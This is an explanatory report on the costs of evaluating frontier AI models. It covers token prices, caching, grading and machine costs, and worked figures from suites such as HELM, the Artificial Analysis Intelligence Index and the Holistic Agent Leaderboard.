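# What it costs to run evaluations on frontier AI models, and who pays

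## What makes up the bill for an evaluation?

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of tasks given to the model under fixed conditions, with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark is an evaluation that its makers publish so that others can use it to compare models. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and before they release it. Government institutes also run them, as do independent evaluators, which are organisations outside government that test models they did not build. To test a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the tester pays for the text the model reads and writes, the computers it works on, the marking of its answers, and the people who design and supervise the test.

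Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the simplest evaluation as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. A chemistry question with an answer key is one example. In an agentic task, the model takes many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The tester then needs a scaffold (Anthropic calls it an "agent harness"), which is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and decides when to call the model. A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and a full pass is one run on every task in a benchmark. Because a model's output varies between attempts, testers often run each task several times and pay for every run.

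### Tokens and their prices

Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word. The list price is what a developer charges outside customers per million tokens. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's product page for its most capable model, lists four rates.

| Kind of token | List price per million |
|---|---|
| New input (text the model reads for the first time) | $10.00 |
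| Cached input (text it has already read in an earlier call) | $1.00 |
| Cache write (new input stored for later calls) | $12.50 |
| Output (text the model writes) | $50.00 |

Output includes the reasoning tokens that many models generate before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts these tokens as output whether or not the provider returns their text, so testers can pay for thousands of words that only the developer sees.

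If GPT-6 Astra answers a 500-token question with 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, the input costs 500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.005 and the output costs 2,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.10. The question therefore costs $0.105, and a test of 3,000 such questions costs $315. Output makes up 95% of the total. If the responses were ten times as long, the test would cost $3,015. On GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI sells at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the original test would cost $63 if the responses were the same length as Astra's.

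A price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task because models differ in how much they write and how they split text into tokens. GPT-6 Astra's rates are 2.5 times those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it cost only about 60% more per task at the highest reasoning effort, since it used fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes that prices generally refer to the tokens of each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same page of text can come to a different number of billable tokens on two models.

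Cached input can be the largest part of the bill for an agentic task, though it adds little to the bill for a short question. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that a model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the entire record of the work so far at every step. If that record is 100,000 tokens long and the scaffold sends it to GPT-6 Astra in ten successive calls, the input costs $10 at the ordinary rate. With caching, the tester pays $1.25 to store the text on the first call and $0.10 for each of the nine later calls, or $2.15 in all. Even at a discount, the repeated input adds up, which is partly why long tasks cost so much more than short questions.

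Several conditions change these rates. OpenAI halves them in its Batch and Flex modes and doubles them in its Fast mode, so the 3,000-question test could cost $157.50 or $630. If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input and cache rates double and the output rate rises by half for the whole request. Some tools, such as web search, carry a separate fee per call. Testers limit the total with a spending limit or a token budget, which is the most tokens a model may use on one run before the scaffold stops it. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks, spends at most $10,000 on a single pass through the semi-private task set it uses to test frontier models.

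### The full sum

With the other expenses added, the cost of testing one model is:

> tasks × runs × (new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) + machines + grading + building the test + staff time

The token counts here are averages for one run. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, calculates its token costs the same way and subtracts cached tokens from the input total before applying the full input price. This step is easy to miss but necessary when usage records include cached tokens in that total, as they often do. If a provider charges separately for cache writes, that charge is a fourth term inside the brackets.

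The scaffold affects the cost, although it isn't a separate item on the bill, because it determines how often the model reads, how much context it carries and when it stops. In a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, a project called Exgentic found that costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

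**Machines.** An agent that writes code needs a computer to run that code. For many tasks, a small rented sandbox (an isolated machine) is enough. Tasks that require the model to train other models need graphics processors (GPUs). Testers measure GPU use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour. MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and each attempt gets 24 hours on one Nvidia A10. A full pass therefore takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at the $1.50 per hour that Hugging Face assumes. OpenAI's o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million in one such pass, which brought the total for machines and tokens to roughly $5,500. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, without caching, the same number of tokens would cost $2,025, less than the machines. A current model would use a different number of tokens, but the machine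 hours stay fixed as long as the benchmark allows 24 hours per attempt.

Anthropic divides the graders that score a model's answers into code, language models and humans. Code that checks answers against a key or runs software tests is fast and cheap. A language model can grade open-ended work but costs more. Human graders are slow and expensive, and testers calibrate the model graders against their scores.

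Grading an evaluation can cost more than running it, depending on which model does the grading. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and scores the attempts against 8,316 criteria. By Hugging Face's figures, the attempts cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading them with the small o3-mini model cost $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading them with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or some $16,600, about twice the cost of the attempts. These prices are for an earlier generation of models, but testers still use strong models as graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the judges for one benchmark of office work. Another Artificial Analysis test, on long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria and five attempts per task, which comes to 6,375 verdicts for each model.

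**Staff time** is the cost that published figures most often omit. People have to set up each new model, investigate crashes and read a sample of the transcripts. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, and a person then reviews every question that still has no answer. ARC Prize cites both cost and its team's limited capacity as reasons it cannot verify every submitted system.

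### Building a test and running it

The makers of a benchmark can spread the cost of building it over every model they test, but they pay the cost of running it each time. Suppose a benchmark costs $500,000 to build and $5,000 to run on each model. Testing the first model costs $505,000 in total, but after a hundred models the average falls to $10,000 each. A laboratory that downloads the finished benchmark pays only the $5,000 per model.

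NAS-Bench-101, a 2019 benchmark for algorithms that design neural networks, is an extreme example of using computation upfront to save it later. Building it took more than 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips, to train networks in advance so that later users could look up the results. Without those stored results, each comparison of algorithms would have taken between one and more than 100 GPU-hours, according to Hugging Face.

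Most of the cost of building a frontier benchmark is labour, much of it expert. Someone has to write each task, prepare its software environment and write the grader. Anthropic also advises making a reference solution, a known answer that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable. Developers often skip this kind of validation, or at least it often misses faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of them, such as missing instructions, broken environments or wrong answer keys. People who reviewed a sample of 56 major findings fully confirmed 73%, so the true share of faulty tasks could well be lower. Even so, a realistic building budget has to include checking and repair. After the release of Terminal-Bench 2, a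 test of command-line work, its maintainers proposed fixes to 22 of its 89 tasks.

The "one-time" cost of creating a benchmark can recur. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, partly because testing exposes the semi-private tasks to outside companies' systems and some may leak. Artificial Analysis dropped an instruction-following test from its main index in June 2026 because leading models no longer differed enough on it. When a benchmark has a short useful life, its cost is spread over fewer models.

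### Four meanings of "cost"

A published cost for an evaluation can refer to four different amounts.

The cost given for an evaluation may be the amount on the invoice. This can differ from the developer's list price because resellers add charges. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, for example, used models through Amazon's cloud at 10% above the standard rates.

The reported cost of an evaluation may be an estimate based on list prices. The tester multiplies the number of tokens used by published rates, regardless of what anyone paid. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine-learning models for physics, describes its figures as "API-equivalent token charges, not invoices or subscription allocations". (An API is the interface through which software calls a model.) ARC Prize also reports costs at retail rates.

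The bill may reflect discounts or donated credits. METR, an independent evaluator that takes no funding from AI companies, uses what it calls significant free tokens. Its *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied them. A test run on these tokens adds little to METR's expenses but might have cost an ordinary customer a great deal.

When a developer tests its own model, it bears the cost of serving the model instead of buying tokens at retail prices. The evaluation uses computing capacity that the developer could have used for research or sold to customers, and outsiders cannot look up the value of that capacity on a price list.

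A customer pays $315 for the 3,000-question test, or half that in Batch mode, while an evaluator with donated credits pays nothing. All of them could truthfully report an imputed cost of $315, whatever they paid. None of these figures shows what the test costs OpenAI to run.

Research papers most often report imputed list prices, but even these often cannot be compared with one another, partly because they treat caching differently. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of brain recordings, charges all input at the full rate. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) does the same, on the ground that providers' caching is too uncertain to model. Artificial Analysis applies each model's typical rate of cache use rather than the rate in the test itself. It began reporting cached input only in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so its earlier totals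 are not directly comparable with later ones. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports $25.72 for 80 command-line tasks on GPT-5.4, with an average of 20,000 new input tokens, 49,000 cached and 17,000 output per task. Without the discount for cached input, the total would be about $34, a third more.

Prices also change. *EEGAgentBench* used $5 and $30 per million input and output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 9 September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed the price as $4 and $20. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which has agents play board games, priced one model at its peak-hour rate and another at a promotional rate. Cost records can be incomplete. *NatureBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on published scientific results, lacked complete output token counts for some models. It estimated them at one token per four characters of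 visible text, which is likely to miss hidden reasoning. *AppSci-Bench* calculated its costs from token counts because the dollar amounts in its logs did not consistently cover every call.

The estimated cost of an evaluation can depend heavily on the assumed token price. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model once, in December 2024, before the model had a public price, and later revised its cost estimate using the same token count. The first estimate for the most compute-heavy setting was about $3,400 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated with the rates for o1-pro, then the most expensive model on the market, and Sherwood News reported that the figure might be as high as $30,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the organisation switched again in December 2025, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

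## What does a broad benchmark suite cost to run on one model?

A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks that testers run together to measure a model across several fields. Running a broad suite on one model usually costs between a few hundred dollars and about $11,000 in tokens at list prices.

### HELM in 2022

Stanford University's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) is an early suite with detailed public cost figures. The team tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, including question answering, news summaries and the detection of toxic comments. The models processed 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. The team put the cost of running the commercial models at $38,001. It ran another ten models itself, because their developers had released them for public download, which took about 19,500 GPU-hours.

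The most expensive commercial model to evaluate was AI21's J1-Jumbo, at $10,926. The cheapest was OpenAI's code-cushman-001, at $85, but the team ran only about 60,000 queries on this coding model, a tenth as many as on most others. The cheapest general-purpose model was OpenAI's text-ada-001, at $168. It processed 419 million tokens, while text-davinci-002 processed 467 million and cost $9,337. The tests were much the same for every general-purpose model, so the price per token accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost between them.

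The open models took between 540 GPU-hours (GPT-NeoX) and 4,200 (BLOOM). These figures are only roughly comparable because the models ran on different processors. GPT-J is less than a third the size of GPT-NeoX but took 860 hours, mostly on older consumer graphics cards, while GPT-NeoX ran mainly on faster A100s.

The $38,001 is an imputed cost, since the developers supplied free credits. It excludes three private models from Anthropic and from Microsoft and Nvidia, which processed 1.6 billion tokens, or 13% of the total, at their developers' expense. The figure looks too low even for the models it covers. The paper's separate entries for the commercial models add up to $43,230, which is $5,229 more. That gap is exactly three times the $1,743 listed for each of four Cohere models, so the team probably counted that charge once instead of four times.

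Hugging Face later estimated the combined cost of HELM at roughly $100,000, which is plausible but on the high side. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Hugging Face assumes for the newer H100 processor, running the open models would have cost $48,750. Adding the commercial models brings the total to about $87,000, or $92,000 with all four Cohere entries. A fair share of the GPU-hours used consumer cards, which are usually cheaper to rent. Even at $100,000, the average is only about $3,300 per model.

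Most of this money paid for text the models read. A typical query contained five worked examples and then the question, and the answers were short. The team's sample settings allow one token for a multiple-choice answer and 128 for a news summary. The team also repeated the tests three times with different worked examples.

The same design would be very expensive to run on a model that reasons before it answers. Text-davinci-002 received about 600,000 queries, and if GPT-6 Astra answered each with 2,000 tokens, the output alone would cost about $60,000. Other researchers have since shown that a far smaller version of HELM ranks models in nearly the same order, and newer suites contain far fewer tasks.

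### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs its Intelligence Index on new models as developers release them and publishes the cost, so readers can follow one suite over time. Version 5.0.1 has nine benchmarks with a total of 5,156 tasks. Artificial Analysis runs the tasks in five of the benchmarks three or five times, for a total of 6,252 attempts per model. That is about a hundredth of the queries in HELM, but many of the attempts are very long.

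Two of the benchmarks consist of single questions: AA-Omniscience has 3,000 on factual knowledge, and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 difficult academic ones. They make up 78% of the tasks and 25% of the score. Most of the other benchmarks are agentic. In AA-Briefcase, for example, the model has 91 assignments from simulated office projects with thousands of source files, and it can take up to 500 turns on each. Other benchmarks cover business software, changes to open-source code and scientific work on a command line. (The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a suite made up entirely of agentic benchmarks, cost about $40,000 for nine models.)

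Until mid-2026, the usual cost figure was the total for running the whole index on one model. The labels in brackets below are reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model writes before it answers.

| Date | Model | Cost to run the index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (high) | $859 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | $1,201 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,498 |
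| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 (maximum) | $2,304 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,486 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.3 | $395 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about $900 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | about $3,400 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | about $4,800 |

The November totals come from DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, and the February totals from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis itself. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives the total for Opus 4.7 and reports that GPT-5.5 cost 30% less, which works out to about $3,400.

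Price and token use often move in opposite directions from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4 but used about 40% fewer tokens, so running the index cost about 20% more. Anthropic charged less per token for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1, but the model used more tokens. Opus 4.1 wrote 30 million tokens at $75 per million, so its output cost $2,250. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 wrote 48 million tokens, which cost $1,200 at $25 per million.

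The threefold rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 in the table is not a clean comparison, because Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of the index between the November and February measurements. VentureBeat reports that the new version dropped three older benchmarks, on general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The Decoder puts Opus 4.6 at 58 million output tokens, which it says is twice as many as Opus 4.5 used. That implies Opus 4.5 used about 29 million on the new version, compared with 48 million on the old one. The rise from $2,486 for Opus 4.6 to $4,800 for Opus 4.7 is better evidence, since both models took version 4 of the index before its June revision.

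These totals also understate what Artificial Analysis spends. In April 2026 the company calculated them from the tested model's token use and prices, and left out repeated attempts. If it runs every task in a benchmark three times, the total includes only about a third of the spending on that benchmark. The totals also leave out the cost of the models that grade the answers and the machines on which agents work.

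### Cost per task

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a cost per task, which it described as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* instead describes it as an average across the benchmarks, weighted as they are in the index. The June figures may therefore use a different average from the later ones.

Multiplying the index's weighted cost per task by the number of tasks does not give the total bill, because the weights don't match the task counts. AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase each count for 15% of the index, although the first has 3,000 questions and the second only 91 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model cost $17.79 per AA-Briefcase task. If it cost a hypothetical $0.10 per AA-Omniscience question, the tester would spend $300 on AA-Omniscience and $1,619 on AA-Briefcase. Dividing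 the sum by all 3,091 tasks gives an average of $0.62, but weighting the two benchmarks equally, as the index does, gives about $8.95.

| Date and index version | Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, v4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.04 |
| June 2026, v4.1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 |
| June 2026, v4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.78 |
| June 2026, v4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
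| July 2026, v4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 |
| July 2026, v4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | $0.55 |
| July 2026, v4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 |
| September 2026, v4.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 38 | $0.18 |
| September 2026, v4.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| September 2026, v4.3 | GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 42 | $1.40 |
| September 2026, v4.3 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 |
| September 2026, v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | $7.63 |

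The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), and the September figures come from its announcement of version 4.3. In June the most expensive model in the table cost about 80 times as much per task as the cheapest, and in September it was 42 times as much. Cost also depends on the effort setting. GPT-6 Astra cost only $0.82 per task at low effort.

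Costs from June or July are not comparable with those from September. GPT-5.6 Terra went from $0.55 to $1.40 per task without a new release. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubled, from $1.04 to about $2, a figure inferred from Artificial Analysis's statement that Astra cost about 60% more. OpenAI had cut Sol's token prices between the two measurements, so the test must have become more expensive to run. One likely cause is AA-Briefcase, which was not in version 4.1 and made up 15% of version 4.3. At $17.79 per task for Opus 5, it would add $2.67 to that model's weighted average. The harder tasks also lowered scores, and Sol fell from 59 to 47. The cost of running GPT-5.6 Luna, however, fell slightly.

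The published cost for a model can change even within what seems to be a single version of the index. Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in June, but *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI article on a model released in late July, lists Fable 5 at $2.75 with the same score of 60.

### Why the bill rises while prices fall

On version 4.1, a score of 55 cost $0.99 per task with GPT-5.5 and $0.55 with GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling quickly but that testing the leading models remained expensive.

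They took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider for each model. They combined these with scores and token counts from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to work out what each model cost on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, OTIS Mock AIME of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified of faults in real software. The team then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

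> log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score *s* between 0 and 1 is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). A rise from 98% to 99% changes the logit more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost among models with the same score. For GPQA-Diamond it is about −1.67, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 each year (e^1.67 ≈ 5.3).

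The main results exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost, because a buyer looking for the best value would have no reason to choose it.

| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year at the same score | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

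Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a price fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence is good for the science and mathematics questions but weak for software work, where the interval extends below 1, meaning prices may have risen. With all models included, the rates drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

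Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. To exclude these effects, the team looked only at open models, which should sell close to cost because any company can host them, and adjusted for the falling price of computing. The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 per year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs.

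Other estimates of how fast prices fall are higher. The paper cites earlier work by Epoch AI researchers that found token prices falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at a given level of performance. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by a member of Artificial Analysis, gives a fall by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to pricing whole benchmark runs, which include the extra tokens that newer models use.

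Over the same period, the cost of running each benchmark on the best-scoring model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models. Suppose a record score cost $1,000 to obtain last year. At these rates, a tester could get the same score this year for $100 to $200 by choosing a newer, cheaper model. Running the model that now holds the record would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Its tokens may cost no more, but it is usually larger and reasons at greater length. In the paper's example, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but raising the score by one point takes a hundred times as much of it, so the record score costs ten times as much to obtain.

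Higher spending therefore accounts for some of the progress in scores. On GPQA-Diamond, the yearly improvement among the best-value models fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale, when the team held the cost of the run constant. Spending mattered less on the other two benchmarks. The team suggests that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, may have raised those scores without directly making the models more expensive to run.

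The estimate for record-setting models is less certain than the one for fixed performance. Its range is wide, from 3 to 18, partly because the paper's samples contain only five to seven data points per benchmark. A new leader also does not always cost more than the last. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at $2.03 per task, about a quarter less than Fable 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 43% of its cost.

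The price of matching an older model's performance is falling, which saves money for a company choosing a model for routine work. It does little for an evaluator that tests each new frontier model, since the evaluator has to pay whatever the newest model costs. Across all the models in the study, leading or not, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or increased, and running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars.

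### Cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI

The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall sharply, as it has on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first puzzle benchmark. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a pattern changing on a coloured grid, and the solver has to work out the rule. The o3 preview scored 87.5% in December 2024, at a cost that ARC Prize first estimated at about $3,400 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, which is about 6,500 times less, and ARC Prize verified the result. A later estimate put o3's cost at up to $30,000 per puzzle, which would make the factor nearly 58,000 at the upper end.

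This is much faster than any rate in *The Price of Progress*, but it shouldn't be treated as typical because the comparison starts with the o3 preview, which used an exceptional amount of computation. It does fit the finding that prices fall fastest at the highest levels of performance, where the first model to reach a score is often very inefficient.

Testers lose part of this saving when they move to harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.96 per puzzle, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead*. That is nearly twice its cost per puzzle on the first version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% at $3.47 per puzzle.

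## Why do agentic tasks cost so much more than questions?

A model answers an ordinary question in one call. An agent may need dozens of calls to finish a single task, and the scaffold normally resends the whole record of the task so far with each call. Total input tokens therefore grow much faster than the number of steps. If the task also involves training other models, the tester has to rent GPUs for hours at a time.

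### How the input grows

Suppose an agent takes *T* steps, each of them one call to the model, and each step adds *d* tokens to the record. These tokens include both what the model wrote and what its tools returned, such as the contents of a file or an error message. To keep the sum simple, suppose the task description is also *d* tokens long. The first call then reads *d* tokens, the second reads 2*d*, and the last reads *Td*. In total:

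> input tokens = *d* + 2*d* + … + *Td* = *d* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2 ≈ *dT*² / 2

Doubling the length of each step doubles the input, but doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it.

An agent that takes 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each produces a record of 200,000 tokens, but the model reads 10.1 million tokens in total because it rereads the growing record at each step. At GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million tokens, that reading costs $101.

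Caching removes most of this cost. The tester pays the higher cache-write rate of $12.50 per million only once for each token, which comes to $2.50 for 200,000 tokens. The other 9.9 million input tokens are repeats, which cost $9.90 at the cached rate of $1 per million, bringing the total input cost to $12.40.

| Steps of 2,000 tokens | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
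|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $1.10 | $0.34 |
| 50 | 2.55 million | $25.50 | $3.70 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $101 | $12.40 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $618 | $68 |

The last row includes OpenAI's higher rates for prompts over 272,000 tokens, which apply from step 137. Without them, the 200-step task would cost $402, or $44.80 with caching.

Output adds less to the cost because the tester pays the output price for each token only once. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, 100 steps would add 50,000 output tokens, or $2.50. The whole task would then cost $14.90 with caching, about 140 times the $0.105 cost of a 2,000-token answer to a short question from GPT-6 Astra.

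The late steps cost the most because the record of earlier steps, which the model takes as input, is longest by then. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 45 steps to fix a fault in a software library. It made the correct one-line change at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing. The paper estimates that stopping at step 23 would have roughly halved the cost. If every step added the same amount of text, the first 23 steps would account for only 27% of the input tokens, so stopping there would have saved the other 73%.

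Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, because some steps return a single line and others a long file, and scaffolds can summarise or discard old parts of the record. If a scaffold capped the record at 50,000 tokens in the 100-step example, the model would read 4.4 million tokens instead of 10.1 million. Summarising might lose part of that saving, because the cache doesn't yet hold the new summary.

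### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of what agentic tests cost. The Princeton-led team surveyed 30 agentic benchmarks and chose nine, covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. It tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Most benchmarks had a scaffold designed for that kind of task. On three of them the team also tried a general-purpose scaffold, to see how much specialisation helped.

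The models varied widely in price. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. All the costs use list prices from 24 September 2025.

The team carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. The runs used more than 2.5 billion tokens, an average of at least 115,000 each. The average query in Stanford's HELM suite, which consisted mostly of short questions, used about 700 tokens, so one agentic run used as many tokens as about 160 HELM queries. The team ran its tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours but did not reduce the number of tokens.

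The $40,000 paid for more than the main results. The team made 186 passes and analysed 142 of them. Going by the published averages, those 142 cost about $30,400, so the other 44 presumably account for most of the rest. The team spent about $1,000 testing models with the official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark, then discarded the results after discovering that the scaffold contained examples from the test itself.

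Hugging Face cites a second total, $46,000 for 242 passes, and calls it an independent reproduction by a researcher named Ndzomga. A Franck Ndzomga is one of the leaderboard's authors, so the two totals may not be fully independent. They are fairly close, averaging $215 per pass for the first and $190 for the second.

Costs varied widely between benchmarks. An average pass on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, cost $13. The table covers five of the more expensive benchmarks.

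| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Average cost per pass | Average per task | Cheapest and most expensive pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of published papers | 45 | $109 | $2.42 | $2.05 to $510 |
| SciCode (with tools) | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $203 | $3.12 | $5.23 to $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in real software | 50 | $326 | $6.52 | $4 to $1,790 |
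| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $368 | $2.23 | $7.80 to $1,686 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $452 | $1.51 | $5.03 to $1,610 |

The averages cover only the 142 passes in the main analysis, while some of the ranges include extra models. On every benchmark in the table, the most expensive pass cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices explain much of this gap, since input tokens for Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as those for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the costs for SWE-bench Verified Mini are also too high, because the team priced cached text at the full input rate for one of the two scaffolds.

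The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected the tests to cost about $20,000. It used Claude Sonnet 4 instead, and four passes cost $3,760 in total.

SciCode gives the most direct comparison between questions and agentic tasks. Models attempted the same 65 problems in two setups, one where they wrote code straight from a prompt and another where they could also run code and search Wikipedia before answering.

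| Model | Cost and score with a plain prompt | Cost and score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.12, 1.5% | $5.23, 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.79, 3.1% | $52.11, 0.0% |
| o4-mini (low effort) | $1.74, 9.2% | $46.30, 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.82, 6.2% | $69.39, 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $5.10, 0.0% | $191.41, 3.1% |
| o3 | $6.03, 4.6% | $111.11, 9.2% |

Tools made the test between 12 and 66 times as expensive in all nine model settings that the team tested both ways. Three settings scored higher with tools, four scored lower and two scored the same. These differences in score are too small to show much about the value of tools, since a gap of 4.6 percentage points is only three problems.

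Repeated input was the main expense for some models, but output can cost more when a model reasons at length at every step. On SciCode with tools, Claude Opus 4.1 generated 1.43 million output tokens, which cost $107 of its $625 total. If all input was charged at full price, the remaining $518 paid for about 34.5 million input tokens, or 24 for every output token. GPT-5 generated 13.07 million output tokens, about nine times as many, which cost $131 of its $194 total.

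### Did the extra money buy better scores?

Spending more often didn't improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues plotted cost against accuracy for each benchmark and drew the Pareto frontier, the line through the configurations that give the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven, though often because it cost almost nothing rather than because it scored well.

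Some expensive runs scored lower than much less expensive ones. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use completed 40% for $1,577. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.1 answered 28.5% of the questions for $1,307, while o4-mini at low effort with the same scaffold answered 47.9% for $81. A GAIA run on the leaderboard by April 2026 cost even more. Hugging Face reports that o3 with the general-purpose scaffold scored 28.5% for $2,828.

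On six of the nine benchmarks, the configurations that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 also looks better when compared by tokens instead of dollars. It was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, and on the cost frontier for one. The expensive passes were therefore poor value partly because of prices, which can change quickly. The price of o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

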